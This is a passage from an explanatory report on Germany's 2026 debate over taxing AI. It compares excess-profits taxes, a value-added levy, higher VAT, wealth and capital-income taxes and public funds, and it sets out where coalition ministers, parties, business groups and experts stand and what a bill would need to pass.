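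A well-designed excess profits tax does little damage to ordinary investment, because it doesn't tax projects that earn only a normal return. It is more likely to discourage investment in AI, where investors accept many failures in the hope of one enormous success. If the state takes a share of the successes without sharing in the losses, risky projects become less attractive.

The bigger problem is that hardly any AI profit is taxable in Germany. The invented company's Munich office makes €0.8 million, so even a 100% tax would raise only that much. Microsoft's German margin of less than 6% would be modest under almost any definition of excess profit. Tax treaties don't allow Germany to unilaterally apply Microsoft's worldwide margin of about 44% to the company's German sales. If it could, profit above a 10% margin would come to about $4 billion, and a 33% tax on that would raise $1.3 billion.

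An excess profits tax on AI would first need stricter rules against profit shifting, such as a higher minimum tax or a division of profits among countries based on sales, as in the stalled OECD plan. Germany could try to put pressure on AI companies on its own by not letting customers deduct payments to sellers in low-tax countries. This would raise taxes on German businesses that buy from those sellers, such as machine builders that buy a chatbot from a company in Dublin.

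### Profits or automation: the *Surplus* exchange

In *Brauchen wir eine KI-Steuer?*, a November 2026 debate in the business magazine *Surplus*, Jirmann and Hauser (2026) disagree about whether to tax profits or automation. Julia Jirmann, tax adviser at the German tax justice network, says an AI tax misses the problem. She calls for effective international rules against profit shifting, an excess profits tax and a tax on billionaires. Max Hauser, an editor at the magazine, thinks an AI tax makes sense if it taxes automation.

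These taxes would raise very different amounts in the case of the mail-order company. An excess profits tax would probably not apply to such an ordinary business, so the company would pay only the usual tax of about €123,000 on its €410,000 of additional profit. Rules against profit shifting could bring Germany a share of what the chatbot's seller earns, but on a €100,000 contract this would be at most a few thousand euros a year. A tax on automation could raise far more from the mail-order company, and Germany would not need another country's permission to collect it.

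Jirmann nevertheless has the better case on how to define the tax, because companies already calculate their profits, while nobody can reliably count the jobs that a chatbot replaced. Economists' models of robot taxes also support rates of only a few percent, far too low to replace the contributions on a wage. The strongest argument for Hauser's side is that Jirmann's measures could take years to agree on and would not by themselves send money to the social insurance funds. The value-added levy would deal with both problems at the mail-order company without a definition of automation, though it would share the problem of profits moving abroad.

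### Capital income and wealth

If AI moves income from wages to profits, the state can also tax the people who own the companies. Germany taxes private interest, dividends and gains on shares at a flat rate of about 26.4%, including the solidarity surcharge. It taxes wages at rates of up to 45%. The coalition agreed in July 2026 to reform the top income tax rate, according to vorwärts' *Reformplan der Koalition* (2026). That rate applies to high salaries but not to dividends under the flat tax, so the reform alone does not shift taxation from wages to capital income.

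The gap between the two rates is smaller than it looks, because a company pays tax on its profit before it pays a dividend. Of €100 in profit, about €30 goes to company taxes and €18.50 to tax on the €70 dividend. If the dividend were subject to 42% income tax plus the surcharge, the total tax would rise from €48.50 to about €61. This would encourage owners to leave profits in their companies and could make it harder for start-ups to find investors.

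Taxes on owners have the advantage that they apply wherever an AI company books its profit. A German resident who holds Microsoft shares, for example, owes German tax on the dividends. Germany has to subtract the 15% that the United States withholds, so it collects about 11% of the dividend. But most owners of the large AI companies don't live in Germany, and OpenAI has no profit to distribute.

The SPD draft would also use capital income to fund social insurance. This is feasible, since self-employed people who choose public health insurance already pay contributions on their interest and dividends. But in 2026 health contributions apply only to the first €5,812.50 of monthly income, so a clerk with modest savings could pay more while a rich shareholder paid nothing extra. A contribution aimed at large fortunes would need a much higher ceiling.

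A tax on billionaires could raise more. According to the usual rich lists, Germany's billionaires own at least €600 billion, so a 2% annual tax might raise about €12 billion if none of them moved away. That would replace the revenue lost from a 1.5% fall in the wage bill. The tax's main weakness is that much of this wealth is hard to value, because it is in family companies that have no share price. Germany stopped collecting its general wealth tax in 1997 after the Constitutional Court objected that it valued real estate too low compared with other assets. The Basic Law also gives the revenue from a wealth tax to the states, so social insurance would again depend on a transfer.

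### Higher VAT

VAT is the easiest tax to increase, because companies already collect it and parliament only has to change the rate. It raised €302.1 billion in 2024. Raising the standard rate of 19% by one percentage point would bring in roughly €14 billion a year, enough to replace the revenue lost if the wage bill fell by almost 2%.

In 2007, Germany raised the standard VAT rate from 16% to 19% and used the revenue from one of the three percentage points to cut unemployment insurance contributions. This made employing people cheaper and moved part of the cost of unemployment insurance to imported goods. If Germany did something similar today, the higher VAT would also apply to AI subscriptions that private customers buy from abroad.

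VAT does little harm to investment, but it takes a larger share of poorer households' income. A household that spends €2,000 a month on goods taxed at the standard rate would pay about €17 more a month for each percentage point added to that rate. An employee, unlike a pensioner, would get some of that back through lower unemployment contributions. Parliament could soften the effect by lowering the reduced rate on food, but this would give up part of the revenue.

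### Public stakes in AI companies

The state could also become a shareholder and use the dividends or gains to replace lost revenue. This is one possible meaning of the SPD's "AI dividend", and Bernie Sanders wants something similar in the United States. Congress could perhaps require American companies to hand over shares, but Germany would have to buy them at the market price.

The state would need a fund of about €267 billion to withdraw €8 billion a year at a rate of 3%. Germany's previous government planned a smaller fund, the *Generationenkapital*, for the pension insurance. It wanted to invest about €200 billion by the mid-2030s, largely with borrowed money, but the coalition collapsed in 2024 before the law passed. Interest on the debt would considerably reduce the benefit of such a fund. If the state borrowed the full €200 billion at 3% interest and the shares returned 6% a year,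 it would earn €6 billion a year after interest, and it could lose money in a bad decade.

A state fund would avoid the problem of defining AI if it bought shares in thousands of companies. It would not discourage investment either. Large stakes in a few AI companies would be riskier and would give the state a financial interest in companies it has to regulate.

### Which options could replace the revenue

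The table uses the rough estimates above.

| Option | Yield per year | Effect on investment | Ease of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added levy | About €30 billion per percentage point | Negative, small at low rates | Fairly easy, except for banks and the public sector |
| Contributions from all working people | Billions at first, but higher pensions later | Small | Easy |
| Excess profits tax | Almost nothing from foreign AI sellers today | Small for ordinary projects, larger for risky ones | Hard |
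| Rules against profit shifting | About $300 million from Microsoft under the OECD plan | Small | Hard to agree internationally |
| Higher tax on capital income | Depends on the rate and exemptions | Negative, especially for start-ups | Easy |
| Billionaire tax | Up to about €12 billion | Uncertain | Hard for family companies |
| VAT | About €14 billion per percentage point | Very small | Very easy |
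| Public fund of €200 billion | About €6 billion in a good year | Small | Easy if it buys many companies |

VAT is the best of these options for replacing a sudden loss of revenue, provided that poorer households get some of the money back. A low value-added levy would better suit a slow shift from wages to profits, because its revenue would grow with both. Taxes on wealth and capital income would make either choice fairer. Rules against profit shifting are worth pursuing for their own sake, but Germany can't base its pension funding on an agreement that the United States has rejected.

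Germany doesn't have to choose yet, since AI seems to have eliminated few jobs there so far. The think tank cep, whose study the MLP article cites, warns that a pension reform without a way to adjust it later is "built on sand" if the wage share shifts. cep calls for binding monitoring of wages and value added in each industry, which MLP supports. Parliament could also decide in advance how far the wage share would have to fall before part of the social insurance contributions was based on value added instead of wages. Companies would then know the rule before they invested, and the social insurance funds would not have to wait for a new coalition to agree on one.

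## Who supports and who opposes the tax

Germany's governing coalition is divided over an AI tax, most sharply within the CDU. Two CDU ministers, Wildberger and Karin Prien, have spoken in favour of one, while Chancellor Friedrich Merz and economy minister Katherina Reiche have reservations. The SPD, the Greens and the Left also want more tax revenue from AI, but they don't all want the same tax. As of early December 2026, the coalition was still only debating the idea.

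### Before the interview

The Social Democrats raised the subject first, when labour minister Bärbel Bas called for a tax on AI profits in spring 2026. Her ministry oversees the Federal Employment Agency and pays the federal subsidy to the pension insurance, so she would soon have to deal with both expensive retraining and falling contributions.

On 2 July, the coalition committee promised to promote "the entire field of artificial intelligence" along with cars, chemicals and other industries (Bundesregierung, 2026). A government can promote AI in Germany and still tax AI sales, most of which are made by American companies. But opponents of a tax can now cite a decision that the SPD supported too.

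The SPD parliamentary group returned to the subject at a retreat on 3 and 4 September. An agency report from the day before was headlined *SPD will KI-Gewinne stärker besteuern* (2026), or "SPD wants to tax AI profits more heavily". The position paper the group adopted is vaguer about what to tax.

The pro-business FDP came out against the tax before the vote. On 3 September it accused the SPD of misjudging "the dramatic situation in the country", according to *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026). The FDP lost all its seats in the Bundestag in 2025, so it can't vote on the tax there. But it competes with the CDU for business owners' votes, which gives CDU ministers a reason to be cautious about the tax.

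The internet industry association eco rejected the plan on the day of the vote. Its chair, Oliver Süme, said that AI must not put Germany "at a competitive disadvantage" and that new levies would make AI more expensive to use (eco, 2026). Many of eco's members sell digital services, so some could owe an AI tax.

Süme cited a study that eco had commissioned from the consultancy IW Consult. It found that new products and services supported by AI already bring companies in Germany more than €120 billion in turnover. He meant this as an argument against taxing AI, but it also shows how much the effect of the tax depends on which revenue it covers. If Germany taxed all turnover made with the help of AI, a 3% rate on €120 billion would raise €3.6 billion a year, almost 50 times the €76 million from a tax on AI sales. German manufacturers would pay much of it. Süme's warning makes sense for a tax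 that broad, but much less for one limited to chatbot subscriptions and model access.

The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil of the SPD, was already in a dispute with Reiche over his general tax reform. dpa-AFX's *Steuerstreit* (2026) reports that on 1 September he criticised her for acting as "an opposition in the government". Wildberger's interview six weeks later added the AI tax to the coalition's disagreements.

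### The dispute in the coalition

Karin Prien, the federal minister for education and family affairs and a deputy leader of the CDU, came out in favour of taxing AI on 29 October, after Wildberger had retreated. "We have to arrive at new forms of taxation," she said (dpa-AFX, *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung*, 2026). Her support carries some weight in the party because she belongs to its leadership, whereas Wildberger came to politics from business only in 2025.

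Prien's reasons also differ from Wildberger's. She spoke to the magazine *Stern* about expected job losses and what AI means for young people starting their careers, according to SecurityDog's forum post *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster's news programme *Tagesschau*. Her ministry is responsible for schools and young people. The German employment data support her concern, but the retraining Wildberger wanted to fund would do little for people looking for a first job.

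Prien argued that if value creation essentially runs through AI, the state must tax it as well. As with Wildberger's statement, accounts of hers differ. The forum post calls her proposal a tax on turnover, and an AfD press release from five days later calls it a tax on company profits. Her reported words fit neither description exactly, because value creation is neither turnover nor profit.

Klingbeil wants to have the proposals examined, according to the introduction to Jirmann and Hauser's debate in *Surplus*. This does not commit him to anything, as the coalition has been examining the platform levy without a result since 2025. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* reports that culture commissioner Wolfram Weimer's office said it would also look at the EU's new tax proposals with an open mind.

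Klingbeil has reasons to take his time. His officials would have to write a difficult law, and the revenue would probably go to the states rather than to his budget. But he is a Social Democrat already fighting with the CDU over taxes, so it helps him that a CDU minister has proposed taxing large technology companies.

Reiche wants companies to introduce AI before the state taxes it. Merz has so far been rather critical of the idea, according to SecurityDog's summary. *Surplus* lists Reiche and Merz as opponents and Wildberger and Prien as supporters. But three days after that list appeared, Wildberger put the tax off to the long term (Unternehmen-Heute). That is very close to Reiche's position on timing, though the two may still differ on whether there should be a tax at all.

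Merz's position is less clear, because his government has reportedly become open to an EU digital tax that would fall on many of the same American companies and could provoke the same American tariffs. However, the EU tax would reduce what Germany pays to the EU and would not apply to AI subscriptions. Merz could consistently support it and reject Wildberger's tax if he mainly wants German companies to adopt AI quickly.

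### The other parties

The Left's position is closest to what Wildberger said in the interview. Two days after it appeared, Donata Vogtschmidt, the party's spokeswoman on digital policy in the Bundestag, accused the government of dithering and called for a digital tax on turnover generated in Germany. Die Linke im Bundestag's *KI-Steuer* lists what this tax should cover: advertising, social media, search engines, trade in user data, online marketplaces, platform services and AI applications. Including AI applications would close the main gap in Europe's existing digital taxes, which don't apply to most paid chatbots.

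Vogtschmidt wants the tax to accompany stricter rules for platforms and calls the present situation "the digital expropriation of Europe". Her reason for supporting the tax has little to do with jobs, and she does not mention a retraining fund in her statement.

The Greens called for an AI tax on international technology groups on 2 December and would spend the money on education or on stabilising social insurance (*Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen*). The €76 million a year from a 3% tax would be useful for a school programme, but it equals only about an hour of the social insurance funds' income.

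At their party conference in Berlin four days later, the Greens backed a European expansion of AI. *Grünen-Parteitag debattiert über KI* (Schulze, 2026) reports that they want the EU to put €100 billion into AI infrastructure. Delegates who wanted environmental conditions attached did not get them. The Greens thus combine a tax on foreign suppliers with support for European ones, which is a coherent industrial policy. This combination would also make it hard for Germany to tell Washington that the tax is neutral.

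The AfD opposes the tax. Its deputy leader Sven Tritschler accused Prien of wanting an AI tax instead of AI innovation in the headline of a press release of 3 November, *Sven Tritschler* (2026). The AfD opposes all new taxes, so its rejection is weak evidence about this one in particular.

### Business associations and technology companies

Birgit Janik's statement for the e-commerce association bevh, carried by Mittelstand Cafe on 16 October, is the clearest rejection from companies that buy AI. She correctly describes Wildberger's aim as making AI companies share the cost of change at work, but she objects to the tax's effect on their customers. Her objection applies only to the extent that AI companies pass the tax on to those customers.

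The digital industry association Bitkom made a similar argument a year earlier about Weimer's platform levy. It welcomed the aim of strengthening German media but said that the levy would weaken Germany as a location for digital business and slow digitalisation (Bitkom, 2025). This objection could be made against almost any tax on digital products, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether an AI tax would be worse than, say, higher VAT or higher social contributions, which also cost companies money.

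Employers as a group have mixed interests in the tax, although they applauded Wildberger's statement that "we have enough taxes". They and their employees already pay for most retraining through unemployment insurance, so an AI tax that increased total funding for retraining could spare them a rise in contributions. A bakery with 30 employees and one chatbot subscription would gain, whereas an insurer replacing its call centre with AI might lose. Trade unions have a similar interest in the funding because their members pay the other half of the contributions. Employers and unions each fill a third of the seats on the Federal Employment Agency's board, so both would also have a say in how the agency spent the money.

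Some of the companies that would pay the tax are less hostile than the associations. ai-monitor's *#tokensteuer #whynot* (2026) links to an ntv report of early December headlined "Even tech bosses demand tax on AI tokens". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already suggested a rate of 3%. Because such a tax would cost AI companies money, their support is more credible than a lobbyist's objection. But they also stand to gain from a 3% tax that applies to every competitor. It would cost them little compared with some of the alternatives under discussion in America, such as a large public stake in their companies, and supporting it shows goodwill when many people fear for their jobs.

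### Economists and tax campaigners

The day after the interview, ntv asked several experts where the money for social insurance would come from if software took over more and more work. They said an AI tax would not address the cause of the crisis and warned that it could harm smaller firms and competitiveness. The headline of ntv's report quotes the verdict that the tax "won't save the welfare state".

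That verdict is right, but Wildberger had not claimed otherwise. He wanted the tax to fund retraining. The experts' other two warnings depend on the rate, and at 3% most firms would hardly notice the cost.

ntv's first report on the interview also brought in Marcel Fratzscher, the head of the economic research institute DIW. He called for more state control of AI and warned of a "threat to our existence". This is a demand for regulation. A country could tax AI heavily and leave it uncontrolled, or license every model and tax none, so his warning doesn't count as a vote for or against Wildberger's plan.

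The German tax justice network is hard to class as simply a supporter or an opponent. In *Surplus*, its tax adviser Julia Jirmann rejects an AI tax. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* quotes her colleague Christoph Trautvetter, who supports the EU's digital tax as "an important step against the dominance of the tech oligarchs". Both want technology groups to pay more, probably far more than Wildberger wants. They object to the low tax these groups pay on their profits, and AI is only one of the things they sell.

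Patrick Cornelißen, who argues for a levy on value added, thinks Wildberger asked the right question but disagrees with his answer, because a tax on AI sales targets the tool instead of lost jobs. He also wouldn't simply charge companies for cutting staff. He argues that a charge based on a company's average workforce in recent years would shrink to nothing over a few years as the average fell to the new staffing level. He admits that his own levy has a different flaw, because large companies would help pay for job cuts made by others.

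### Whether, when and what to tax

People are arguing about three questions, which much of the coverage treats as one. The first is whether AI should have its own tax. The FDP, the AfD, eco and bevh oppose one because they want to keep AI cheap or taxes low, and Jirmann opposes one because she would rather tax profits and fortunes. Wildberger, Prien, the Left and the Greens support one, at least in principle.

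The Left says action is urgent, and the SPD group wants to broaden the funding of the welfare state step by step. Reiche and Wildberger would wait until companies use AI widely. Neither has said what would happen if job losses came before the growth.

The supporters disagree most about what to tax. The table applies three of their ideas to two companies from the earlier examples. One is the AI company with €100 million in German sales and a Munich office that makes €0.8 million in profit. The other is the mail-order company that replaced ten employees with a chatbot and earns €410,000 more a year as a result. Since the SPD has named no rate, the second row assumes an extra ten percentage points of tax on profit. The third row follows Bill Gates's principle that a machine should be taxed about as much as the workers it replaces.

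| Taxed | Supporters | AI company pays | Mail-order company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales, at 3% | Wildberger in the interview; the Left, as part of a digital tax | €3 million | Nothing directly |
| Profit from AI, 10 points more | Bas, much of the SPD | €80,000 | €41,000 |
| Automation, at the level of lost wage taxes and contributions | Hauser, if he follows Gates on the rate | Nothing for its customers' job cuts | €220,000 |

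In the second row, the mail-order company pays half as much as an AI company with €100 million in sales, because nearly all of the AI company's profit is abroad. For Social Democrats who want big technology companies to pay, the tax that Wildberger described would therefore match their party's rhetoric better than the SPD's own tax. But it would not tax employers who keep the wages they save, whom Hauser wants to tax.

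Despite these differences, the coalition could compromise, for example by taxing AI sales now and leaving the question of wages and profits to a pension reform. But Prien, Bas and Vogtschmidt would each have to accept a tax that addresses someone else's concern before her own.

### The steps to a law

A tax bill usually starts in the finance ministry, where officials write a draft, send it to the other ministries, and consult the states and associations. The cabinet then has to adopt it. A bill normally reaches the cabinet only when the ministries concerned have settled their differences, so either Merz or Reiche could stop it at this stage without a public vote.

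| Step | Who decides | Main obstacle for an AI tax |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Finance ministry | Klingbeil wants the proposals examined |
| Cabinet | Chancellor and ministers | Merz and Reiche have reservations |
| First opinion, normally within six weeks | Bundesrat | None, because the opinion is not binding |
| Three readings and committee work | Bundestag | No majority without the CDU/CSU or the AfD |
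| Final vote | Bundesrat | Needs 35 of 69 votes if the states receive revenue |

The Greens or the Left could avoid the first two steps, because parliamentary groups may introduce their own bills. But together with the SPD, they won 269 of the 630 seats in 2025, 47 short of a majority even with full attendance. The SPD and the CDU/CSU have also agreed not to vote against each other in the Bundestag, which helps to explain why the SPD voted against the Greens' digital tax in June although it shared the aim.

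The CDU/CSU decides whether there will be an AI tax before the next election. It and the SPD together have 328 seats, 12 more than they need for a majority. Thirteen dissenters could defeat a bill if the whole opposition also voted against it, but the Left and the Greens would probably support at least some versions.

State governments whose coalition partners disagree usually abstain in the Bundesrat, and when a law needs the Bundesrat's consent, an abstention has the same effect as a no. The states have a reason to agree, because they would receive the revenue from a tax modelled on the one for online betting. But when they asked for a platform levy in December 2025, they wanted the money to go to the media, not to retraining.

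None of these steps had begun by early December. The coalition had no concrete plans at the end of October, according to SecurityDog, and in late November Wildberger, who had started the debate, was trying to slow it down. If Klingbeil's ministry published a draft in spring 2027, the tax could perhaps start in January 2028. Costa's EU tax is another route, but Germany would have to persuade all 26 other countries to include AI sales.

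Waiting for growth, as Wildberger and Reiche propose, would probably take longer than that. Germany has to elect a new Bundestag by March 2029, weeks after President Trump's term ends. A government that wanted to avoid both a slow start for AI and a dispute with Trump would leave the tax to its successor. Any bill unfinished at the election would lapse, and the new parliament would have to start again from a draft.
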